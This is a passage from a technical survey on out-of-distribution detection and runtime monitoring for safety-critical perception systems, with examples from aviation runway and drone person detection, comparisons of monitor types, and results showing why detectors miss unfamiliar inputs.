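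One alternative adds noise to an image at several strengths, removes it with a trained model, and uses several measures to compare the images before and after cleaning. A small classifier given all the measurements correctly identified the source of ImageNet test images 62% of the time, compared with 17% to 23% when given any one of ten standard scores and 34% when given all ten. The method needs more computation, and the classifier learned from labelled examples of each departure, so it can't identify a departure that wasn't among them.

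### Three regions and three monitors

Dario and colleagues organise the choice around three regions in the space of possible inputs: the operating domain, the training distribution and the model scope. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model is in fact correct. Guérin and colleagues, who introduced the idea, write it as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. Retraining the model changes f and with it the model scope, even if the dataset is the same. Nobody can draw this region completely, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input.

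In the map of Dario and colleagues, the training distribution lies inside the operating domain, because engineers normally collect data to represent the domain. This is a simplification, since some training images fell outside the landing cone. The model scope also lies inside the domain but only partly overlaps the training distribution. The map assigns each threat to a monitor.

| Threat | Where the input lies | Monitor | Signals used |
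|---|---|---|---|
| Domain violation | Outside the operating domain | Rule | Other sensors, or measurable properties of the input |
| OOD input | Inside the domain but outside the training distribution | Novelty detector | The input and data about it, before the model runs |
| In-distribution error | Inside the training distribution but outside the model scope | Error predictor | The model's internal features or its outputs |

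The last column differs from common usage. Most methods published as OOD detectors use the model's features or outputs. Dario and colleagues class these methods as error predictors because an odd internal signal could mean either that the input is strange or that the model has misread an ordinary one. By this definition, all nine detectors in the ImageNet-OOD study are error predictors, which makes their weak response to new classes less surprising.

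The map by Hodge and colleagues looks similar but sorts failures by cause. The operating domain C contains a region M that the model represents adequately. The part of C outside M results from insufficient or faulty data, while gaps within M, labelled B, result from the choice of model or the way it was trained. Both count as OOD with respect to the model. If a sign reader fails on an ordinary, well-represented sign, this map therefore classes the input as OOD, whereas Dario and colleagues would call the same failure an in-distribution error.

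Sorting departures by cause helps an engineer choose a repair, such as collecting more data or changing the training, but sorting by threat is more useful for choosing a monitor, because the monitor has to work before anyone knows the cause. Hodge and colleagues also include the whole world, W, on their map. For a car meant to drive anywhere, C equals W, so there is no domain boundary for a rule to check.

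### Whether to look for novelty or for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's real purpose is to reject wrong answers, and that novelty is only a proxy for error. They object that novelty has no clear boundary, as the brightened photographs show. They also cite research finding that, with data as complex as images, even ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between training images. By contrast, correctness is well defined, and developers with labelled data can measure it directly.

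One study simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every OOD image and no others, to see how well OOD detection could stand in for error detection at best. The 54 cases combined two networks, three collections of small photographs and nine departures for each collection: three sets of new classes, three changes in appearance and three kinds of adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image slightly to make a network fail. On new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. It caught a smaller share on the other departures, where it also rejected many correct answers.

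The 93% depends on how many new-class images the test contains. Suppose 1% of inputs in service are of new classes, and the component gets 5% of the rest wrong. Errors make up 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95% of all inputs, and a perfect OOD detector catches only 1/5.95, or about 17%, of them. If departures are rare and ordinary errors are common, most of the benefit has to come from predicting the ordinary errors.

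The choice of target can also change which detector looks best. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of new classes with ordinary photographs, a detector called Max-Logit was slightly better than the confidence baseline at finding new classes but worse at finding wrong answers (0.841 against 0.869). Max-Logit gained its advantage by giving more normal scores to the ordinary photographs that the network got wrong, not by giving more unusual scores to the new classes. This improved its score for novelty but would have made it a worse safety monitor.

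The main reply is that a test of error prediction covers only the errors that somebody has collected. If a component makes no errors on 300 independent test images taken in light rain, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate there is below about 1%, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. If nobody has tested it in snow, they can't claim any upper bound for snow. The component might be right every time, but the safety case would have no evidence of that. Novelty is therefore a reason in itself to reject the output, and the cautious assumption is e = 1, which exceeds the limit 1/(1 + k) for every positive k.

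Guérin and colleagues concede part of this by accepting that a classifier can't be right about a class it has no label for. Three of them also helped write the later three-region map, which includes a novelty detector as well as an error predictor. Dario and colleagues defend the precautionary rejections on the grounds that severe image faults are rare, although in the thickest fog their image check needlessly rejected two thirds of all images. They also warn that an error predictor depends on the model it monitors, so whatever disturbs the model may disturb the predictor too.

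The reply justifies rejecting only inputs that differ in a way the test evidence doesn't cover and that could plausibly affect the answer. Every image is unfamiliar in some respect, so a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would reject them all. Where test evidence does cover a difference, the argument for targeting error is stronger. For example, if tests on many other runways show that the grass beside them makes no difference, the monitor should accept a runway with slightly different grass.

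### A procedure for choosing

The designer can start by listing departures. Some follow directly from the limits of the operating domain. Others are caused by sensor faults, and pilots or drivers can identify more by describing what could appear in the scene and change the correct action. The designer can work through these steps for each one.

1. If a reliable source outside the component can establish that the departure has occurred, use a rule. When an input is outside the operating domain, the rule should apply even if the component might cope, because the safety case makes no claim there.
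2. If the departure is inside the domain and engineers can collect or simulate examples, test the component on them at several strengths. Where its error rate is acceptable, keep the results as evidence and make sure that the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. Where it isn't, retrain the component, build a detector for that particular change, or narrow the domain and return to step 1.
3. For unfamiliar content that nobody can list or collect in advance, use a novelty detector.
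4. For errors on inputs that look ordinary, use an error predictor, and judge it by whether the component's answers were right.
5. If the departure is a change in frequency or in the meaning of a correct answer, assign it to the review of operational data and rule changes, because no check on a single input will find it.

For the runway network, the results might look like this.

| Departure | Does the system's correct action change? | Suggested check |
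|---|---|---|
| Approach at 4 nautical miles | No | Rule on position |
| Fog | Possibly, if it hides the runway | Rule on reported visibility, plus an image measure for local fog |
| Blurred lens | No | Image measure, such as edge content |
| Closed runway with a cross | Yes | Rule using published closures, plus a recogniser trained on crosses |
| An object that nobody listed | Unknown | Novelty detector |
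| Runway missed in an ordinary clear image | No | Error predictor |
| Far more landings at dusk | No | Statistics over many flights |

The closed runway shows why the designer should look for a rule first. A novelty detector might miss the cross because it covers only a small part of the picture, and an error predictor might not flag an error because the network has correctly located a runway. A rule that checks the runway against a current list of closures does not depend on either method.

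The novelty detector is the hardest of these checks to test because its purpose is to catch departures the designer did not anticipate. A partial solution is to choose a few kinds of departure at the start and withhold them from everyone who builds or tunes the detector. The detection rate on each withheld kind, reported separately, is a fairer guide to performance on unanticipated departures than an average over the kinds used in development.

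## Building the detector

Each of these checks measures something and turns the measurement into a score. They range from rules on the aircraft's position, which check the written operating domain directly, to scores computed from the component's own outputs, which check it indirectly. Many papers define a confidence score that is high for familiar inputs. Reversing its sign gives a score that is high for unusual ones.

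### Rules on measured conditions

A rule compares readings from other sensors with the limits in the specification. For readings v₁ to vₙ, with lower limits lⱼ and upper limits uⱼ, it raises an alarm when

vⱼ < lⱼ or vⱼ > uⱼ for any j.

This takes two comparisons per reading, and an engineer can check the logic by eye.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a tool that generates such rules automatically. Engineers define the domain as a tree of conditions with limits at the ends of the branches. The tool then translates the tree into a language for monitoring streams of sensor data, with one alarm condition per limit. The team applied it to logs from a drone and from a simulated aircraft that watched for other traffic. The aircraft's domain ran from 10,000 to 15,000 feet and from 300 to 430 miles per hour,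 because the team had trained its detector only on images from those ranges.

Measuring the conditions is harder. A specification might allow "light rain", which somebody has to define by measurements such as droplet size and rainfall rate. It might exclude cobbled roads, although a car's sensors may not distinguish cobbles from concrete. Even altitude requires a calculation. Satellite positioning gives height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so a monitor has to subtract the terrain height stored in a map to get height above the ground, and any error in the map shifts the limits.

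A rule can detect a departure even when the camera image looks normal. It provides no information about conditions that its sensors don't measure.

### Simple image statistics

Fog and blur change the picture without changing the aircraft's position, so a monitor has to find them in the image. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and chose four quantities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

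- brightness, the mean pixel value of a greyscale copy, divided by 255
- saturation, the mean strength of the colours
- entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8, where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i
- edge share, measured as in the taped-lens example, with a filter response of at least 25 out of 255 counting as an edge.

Entropy is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 1 for an image that uses all 256 grey levels equally. The team used it as a substitute for contrast, which has no standard definition. Haze tends to reduce saturation.

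Fixed limits on these quantities reject very dark or badly blurred images. To compare an image with the training data, engineers compute each quantity for every training image and fit a distribution to its values. Torens and colleagues used a beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to v^(a−1) (1−v)^(b−1), with a and b fitted to the data. The monitor rejects images whose values fall in the extreme tails, for example the outermost 1%. Computing the four quantities takes only a few passes over the pixels.

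A beta distribution can have only one peak between 0 and 1. If half the training images were bright and half were dim, the fitted range would also cover the gap between them, and the monitor would accept a medium brightness that never occurred in training.

Separate checks also ignore how the quantities vary together. Torens and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis distance as well. For a vector v of measurements, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ in the training data, its square is

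D²(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ).

Suppose, for example, that brightness and entropy each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training images. Their correlation ρ is 0.9, because well-lit scenes show more detail. Separate checks accept a value of either quantity if it is within two standard deviations of the mean, or between 0.3 and 0.7.

Image P has a brightness of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.65. Image Q has the same brightness but an entropy of 0.35, perhaps because of bright haze. Both pass both range checks, and both are equally far from the mean in a straight line. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the mean, the formula becomes

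D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For P, z₁ and z₂ are both 1.5, so D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 ≈ 2.4. For Q, z₂ is −1.5, so D² = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45. If the training values follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them have a D² above 9.2. A monitor with that cutoff accepts P and rejects Q.

The Mahalanobis distance can accept inputs that the range checks reject. An image with brightness and entropy both at 0.72 fails both range checks, but its D² is only about 5.1. The accepted region is now a slanted ellipse, which leaves out some corners of the original square and extends beyond others.

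### The DLR flight test

Torens and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested both kinds of check on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The air taxi would use a downward-facing camera to check its landing pad for people and abort the landing if it detected anyone. The team trained a small neural network to detect people, using a public set of aerial photographs and images from earlier flights. The network processed up to 15 images a second on board the drone.

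The team specified one domain for the whole system and a narrower one for the network. The system could operate at altitudes up to 100 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees, in daylight and good weather. The network's domain, described earlier, had a ceiling of 50 metres. The team set these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. People look very small from higher up, fast flight can blur the picture, and tilting the camera changes how much of a person is visible.

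Three sub-monitors checked altitude, speed and camera angle. A fourth compared the drone's position with virtual fences around parts of the airfield. Such fences normally keep an aircraft away from places where it could do harm, but here they also limited what the camera could see. The background inside them was fairly uniform, without the trees, cars and houses that the camera would have picked up beyond the airfield. The position monitor also tracked progress along the planned route, and recorded that the drone arrived late at one waypoint and never came close enough to another.

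A separate monitor computed the four image statistics. A software switch was designed to treat the network's output as trustworthy only when both the operating conditions and the image passed. The operator on the ground saw the results drawn over the live video.

In October 2022 the team made twelve flights along the same waypoints and recorded 6,993 images, with mannequins in place of people. Several flights used a standard profile, flying at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Most of the others, including two at 10 and 15 metres, broke at least one of the network's limits. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins.

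The network performed better inside its domain, which supports setting limits of roughly this kind but doesn't show that the limits are in the right place. To decide whether 55 metres should count as outside, for example, the team would have needed flights at several altitudes around 50 metres. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the domain, and the rules on operating conditions could not have flagged any of those errors.

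The last flight, with tape over the lens, used the standard profile, so its planned altitude, speed and camera angle were all acceptable. Only a check on the image, such as the edge share, could have revealed the blur.

The test also had practical limits. It took place at one airfield in good daylight. The network, the monitors and the switch all ran on the same computer. The team had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so an alarm could not change the flight path.

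### Deriving the domain from data

Experts can easily write a separate range for each operating condition, but they may not know how the permitted value of one condition depends on several others. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the operating domain from recorded operating conditions.

A simple way to do this is to draw the smallest convex shape around the records. That shape fills in any holes, such as combinations of altitude and speed that are impossible or unsafe. Christensen and colleagues instead place a kernel, a smooth bump with a height of 1, on every record xᵢ:

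αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The exponent contains a squared Mahalanobis distance, measured from a single record instead of the overall mean. The method combines the bumps into one value, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

For example, if three nearby records contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.84. The conditions x are inside the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

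The width of each bump depends on the spacing of the records. Σᵢ is diagonal, and its entry for condition k is

(κ − λ) exp(−dᵢₖ / d̃) + λ,

where dᵢₖ is the difference in condition k between record i and its nearest neighbour, and d̃ is the median distance between nearest neighbours. The largest possible entry is κ = d̃² ln N for N records, and λ is a very small minimum. Records in crowded areas get wide bumps that merge, while isolated records get narrow ones and add little to the domain.

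Engineers can also supply points known to be outside the domain. While the affinity at any of these points is above a set limit, the program shrinks the bump that contributes most to it. The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of their order, which makes the result easier to document in a safety case.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true domain was already known, using 622,110 records for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points the method placed inside the domain were really inside. However, at the threshold they calibrated, it recognised only 59% of the points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. They had chosen this threshold so that at most about 10% of new records from the same source would fall outside. That allowance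 doesn't cover valid conditions missing from the records, and the records missed large parts of the domain.

They also removed a region from the vertical data and checked whether each method would wrongly include it. The convex shape accepted 55% of test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the kernel method. Supplying points from the region as known exclusions reduced this to 0.55%.

Each query compares the current conditions with every record, so query time grows with the dataset. The bump widths can also be badly wrong when data are sparse. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold, the region built with the standard widths overlapped the true domain by less than 3%, while narrower bumps achieved up to 59%.

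A more basic objection is that the method shows where records are dense, not where the component is safe. Unsafe conditions in the recordings stay in the domain unless somebody excludes them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method to support expert judgement. Engineers can also compare a dataset with a written domain and notice, for instance, that the dataset contains no landings at dusk, but they can't make that comparison if the dataset itself defines the domain.

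### Learned models of the input

Comparing recorded values in this way is practical for a handful of sensor readings but not for the hundreds of thousands of numbers in an image. If an autoencoder turns an image x into a short code z and rebuilds it as x̂, the usual score is the reconstruction error,

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Because the autoencoder learns only from training images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately, although some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild.

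A variational autoencoder also provides a score based on the code. Its training penalises poor reconstructions, and it also pushes the codes of the training images towards a standard normal distribution. An unlikely code is then a sign of an unusual image. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, define a confidence for a code with m numbers as

conf(z) = (∏ᵢ exp(−zᵢ²/2))^(1/m) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2m).

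The confidence is 1 when every number in the code is zero, and about 0.61 for a typical code, whose ‖z‖² is close to m. Setting a threshold on the confidence is equivalent to setting one on the code's distance from the centre.

Reconstruction error and latent density can disagree. If the autoencoder cannot represent a new object, the code may look ordinary while the rebuilt image lacks the object. An image with an unusual combination of familiar features can have an unlikely code and still be rebuilt well.

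Byun and Rayadurgam added their monitor to a prototype system for taxiing aircraft, where it ran in real time with what they call moderate overhead. Their four example images show normal conditions, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. Confidence roughly followed how common each case was in the training data. Taxiing aircraft sometimes reach the end of a runway, so this monitor may raise alarms in rare but legitimate conditions. The experiment was a feasibility test, and they report no detection rate or false alarm rate.

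The extra network can be large. Byun and Rayadurgam used a two-stage variational autoencoder with 21.9 million parameters to test a classifier with 0.6 million, though they used it to generate test images of handwritten digits rather than to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### Features of the monitored network

A neural network already computes a compressed description of its input. In a large image classifier, the last layer before the output might produce about a thousand numbers, called features, which are usually similar for images of the same class. A monitor can compare an input's features, f(x), with those of the training images without running a second network.

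Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply the Mahalanobis distance to them. They compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

They justify assuming normally distributed features by noting that if each class's features were normal, with the same covariance for every class, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form that standard classifiers use. Other feature distributions can also produce that form, so the normal distribution is a reasonable guess but isn't proven.

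In one experiment, a classifier was trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested with photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the object photographs, a baseline that uses the classifier's confidence caught 32% of the house numbers, while the Mahalanobis distance caught 55%. Two additions raised the 55% to 96%. One alters each image very slightly to lower its distance, which requires an extra calculation through the network. The other uses a weighted sum of the distances from several layers.

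*Igeood* (2022) explains that the method fits those weights to a mixture of in-distribution and OOD images. Lee and colleagues report that tuning them on training images alone maintains performance, but a designer should still check which procedure produced a published figure. *Igeood* also notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, in which case the method uses an approximate one, the pseudo-inverse. Differences in directions where the training features never varied then add nothing to the score.

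Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume any particular shape for the classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales each feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training images, and uses the distance to the k-th closest one as the score:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖.

The drawback is having to store the features of every training image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the Mahalanobis distance as a way to avoid this.

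Box abstraction is simpler still. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the smallest and largest values of each feature among the correctly classified training images of a class. When the network assigns a new input to that class, the monitor raises an alarm if any feature is outside its recorded range.

In a small example from Henzinger and colleagues, one class has five training inputs with the feature pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. An input at (0.03, 0.45) falls outside the box and raises an alarm, but one at (0.04, 0.39) doesn't, although no training input combined those values. The box checks each feature's range separately, so it can miss unusual combinations, as the checks on brightness and entropy did. The researchers reduce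 this problem by dividing each class into clusters and giving each cluster its own box.

The costs differ greatly. The table assumes 1,000 features, 10 classes, 50,000 training images and one box per class.

| Method | Numbers to store | Work per input | Unusual combinations of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | About 1 million | About 10 million multiplications | Detects them if the classes are roughly elliptical |
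| Nearest neighbour, exact search | 50 million | About 50 million multiplications | Detects them for any shape of class |
| Box abstraction | 20,000 | At most 2,000 comparisons | Misses those inside the box |

Approximate search makes nearest-neighbour detection more practical because it is faster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports that such searches take milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

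### Outputs of the monitored network

The cheapest scores use only the component's outputs. A classifier computes a number g_c(x) for each class and converts these numbers, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c(x) = exp(g_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(gₖ(x)).

The confidence baseline uses s(x) = 1 − max p_c(x). The energy score uses the same logits without converting them to probabilities:

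E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(gₖ(x)).

Energy is lower when the logits are larger, and familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. Suppose one image has logits of 9, 4 and 1, while another has 6, 1 and −2. Both have a maximum probability of 0.993, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are about −9.0 and −6.0, so the second image is more unusual by energy.

Both scores require storing only a threshold, not training data. Both reflect how well the classifier separates its own classes, which is the weakness Li, Lu and colleagues identified. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that an abnormal input far from the boundary between classes can still receive a high probability.

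Object detectors add another difficulty because they give a confidence only for the boxes they draw. If a runway detector misses the runway completely, a monitor has no confidence to check.

### Independence from the monitored component

Scores based on features or outputs are cheap because the component has already done most of the work. For the same reason, a disturbance that makes the component fail can also disable its monitor. The chance of an undetected error is

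P(error) × P(no alarm, given an error).

Engineers have to measure the second factor on cases where the component is wrong, rather than use the monitor's overall alarm rate. The factor can change when conditions change.

Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor alongside the image statistics in their runway experiment. The box monitor used the runway network's logits for each box the network drew. The table, calculated from their results, gives the share of the network's errors and the share of its correct outputs that each monitor flagged.

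| Test images | Network's error rate | Image statistics: errors flagged | Image statistics: correct outputs flagged | Box monitor: errors flagged | Box monitor: correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
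| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

On unaltered images, the box monitor flagged errors more than twice as often as correct outputs, while the image statistics flagged both about equally often. Sharing the network's features helped the box monitor here, because brightness and edges contain little information about why a network misreads an ordinary clear picture.

The result reversed under strong noise, where the box monitor flagged only 6% of the errors but 46% of the correct outputs, so an alarm meant the network was probably right. Dario and colleagues warned about this dependence on the model. Missing boxes may have contributed, because the monitor has no logits to check when the network fails to find a runway.

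The image statistics caught every error under noise, but only by rejecting practically every image. They detected the noise reliably but could not identify the noisy images that the network still handled correctly. Under frosted blur, they missed 84% of the network's errors even though they use nothing from the network, so independence from the network does not guarantee detection.

These results support the order that Dario and colleagues chose. Their system first applies rules on operating conditions, then checks image statistics. The box monitor checks only the inputs that pass both, for which the network's features are more likely to be meaningful.

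An autoencoder used as a separate monitor computes its own features, but if it learns from the same images as the component, it also inherits the mistakes in that dataset. More than a third of the public runway images were outside the landing cone, so an autoencoder trained on all of them would treat such views as normal, as would the runway network. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors from their method partly because a learned monitor needs its own training, assurance and even operating domain.

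The learned component and its monitor also share the camera. A monitor has to examine the camera's images to find blur, but if the camera froze and kept sending the last good frame, any check on single images would miss the fault. Comparing the images with the aircraft's motion, as measured by other sensors, could reveal it. On the DLR drone, separate sensors supplied the position and speed readings, but a failure of the shared computer could have stopped the person detector and all its monitors at once.

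## Why detectors miss unfamiliar inputs

Even when the camera and computer work properly, a detector can give an unfamiliar image an ordinary score. Li and colleagues argue that this should be expected of a detector built on a classifier, because it measures whether features are atypical or outputs are uncertain, not whether the input is novel. An input from a different distribution can have ordinary features and a confident label.

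### New content with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can tell a cat from an airplane or a truck by its fur or legs, which dogs also have, so nothing in the training had rewarded the network for learning how dogs and cats differ.

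A runway network could fail in the same way on a long, straight taxiway if its training images contained nothing else that resembled a runway.

A feature score can miss a new object for two reasons. The features may lack the information needed to distinguish it from familiar objects, or the useful features may be swamped by many others. To measure the two effects, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a detector with access to examples of the unfamiliar images. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar photographs from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on held-out photographs. One minus the classifier's AUROC estimates the error due to indistinguishable features.

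The second effect, error due to irrelevant features, was estimated by keeping the Mahalanobis distance, reducing the features to the directions in which the combined images varied most, and measuring the improvement. The number of directions was 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC.

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the distance with selected features 0.87, and the oracle 0.92. Of the 0.25 shortfall from a perfect score of 1, irrelevant features account for 0.12, indistinguishable features for 0.08, and other weaknesses of the distance for 0.05. Vision transformers are a more recent type of network, and in the two tested, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

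Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong. A linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might separate some images that a flat one can't. The oracle is still a useful estimate of what a given set of features can support.

### Ambiguous old inputs and confident mistakes

Output scores can miss unfamiliar inputs, and they can also flag familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier may reasonably divide its confidence among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, and networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Output scores distinguished them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A runway network might be similarly unsure about two parallel runways, even though the view is well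 inside its operating domain.

The opposite failure, accepting an unfamiliar input, is more dangerous. One small network was trained only on cars and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Large networks made similar mistakes. A standard ImageNet classifier was as confident about photographs of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence baseline also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones, across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images.

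### What the usual remedies achieve

Li and colleagues combined the two kinds of score by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised confidence score. This helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants or on ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives a dog and a cat the same features, neither score can distinguish them, because the network computes its outputs from those features.

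Outlier exposure adds example outliers to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over its classes for them. In a test on small photographs, this improved detection of most sets of new classes but not of handwritten digits, which looked very different from the example outliers. It also made the classifier less accurate on familiar images and reduced its accuracy under changes in appearance by more than 10%. For a landing aid that has to work in light haze, the lost accuracy could outweigh the better detection. Suitable examples are also hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that training outliers rarely represent the full range of inputs a detector will meet in use.

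A designer can also give the classifier an extra "unseen" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. More familiar data makes the networks agree more, although unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They tested a statistical approximation to an ensemble, applied to the last layer of one network, and found that its detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument may apply less to full ensembles, because deep networks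 can agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Larger models with broader training did better than any of these. On ImageNet-OOD, the Max-Logit detector accepted 80.4% of unfamiliar images with a standard network and 44.8% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a very large image collection. Even with that model's features, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best practical detector did worse.

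### Why a model of the training data is not enough

A monitor could use a generative model instead of the classifier. The model estimates a density p(x), which should be high for inputs like the training data, so the monitor could reject any input with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They trained Glow, a generative model, on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300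 fewer bits per image. A detector that flags images with low likelihood would therefore flag the familiar photographs first.

Two other kinds of generative model, including a variational autoencoder, behaved similarly. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the average and variance of the pixel values. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that the effect is particularly common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. Such a monitor might therefore rate a featureless bank of fog as more normal than a clear view of an airport.

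Better modelling does not necessarily solve the problem. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is unfamiliar as

π/(1 − π) × p_out(x)/p_in(x).

A density model estimates only p_in, the density of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a single measurement, normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but a designer would have to know that unfamiliar values tend to be high.

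The point of highest density may also be a very unusual input. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away from it. The confidence that Byun and Rayadurgam compute from an autoencoder's code is likewise highest at a point where training codes almost never occur.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that an unusually high value also raises an alarm. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on which property the test measures. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian is highly unusual in its distance from the origin,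 but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is typical.

### When detection is provably unlearnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can detect every kind of unfamiliar input without further assumptions. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given only familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in all of these situations as the data grow.

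The first obstacle is that some familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike. Suppose hazy views make up 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a monitor can sort all other images perfectly. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, accepting hazy views causes errors on 0.5α of all inputs, while rejecting them causes errors on 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below 2/7, or about 29%, and rejecting is better above it. The training images, however many there are, reveal neither α nor the 50% figure, so the algorithm can't determine which choice is better.

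Fang and colleagues show that this makes learning impossible whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap and the available rules include one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and another that makes none on unfamiliar inputs. For a monitor that only accepts or rejects, "accept everything" and "reject everything" are two such rules.

Removing the overlap is not sufficient. Detection is still unlearnable over all non-overlapping situations if three conditions hold:

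- for every input, at least one available rule would reject it
- the set of rules has limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension
- there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet the second condition. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty goes beyond choosing a threshold.

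*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain impossible even when the detector may use any rule and there is no fixed limit on the data required. This is because any finite dataset has gaps. If a detector accepts inputs that fall in the gaps, it may accept out-of-distribution inputs, and if it rejects them, it may reject in-distribution inputs that it hasn't yet seen.

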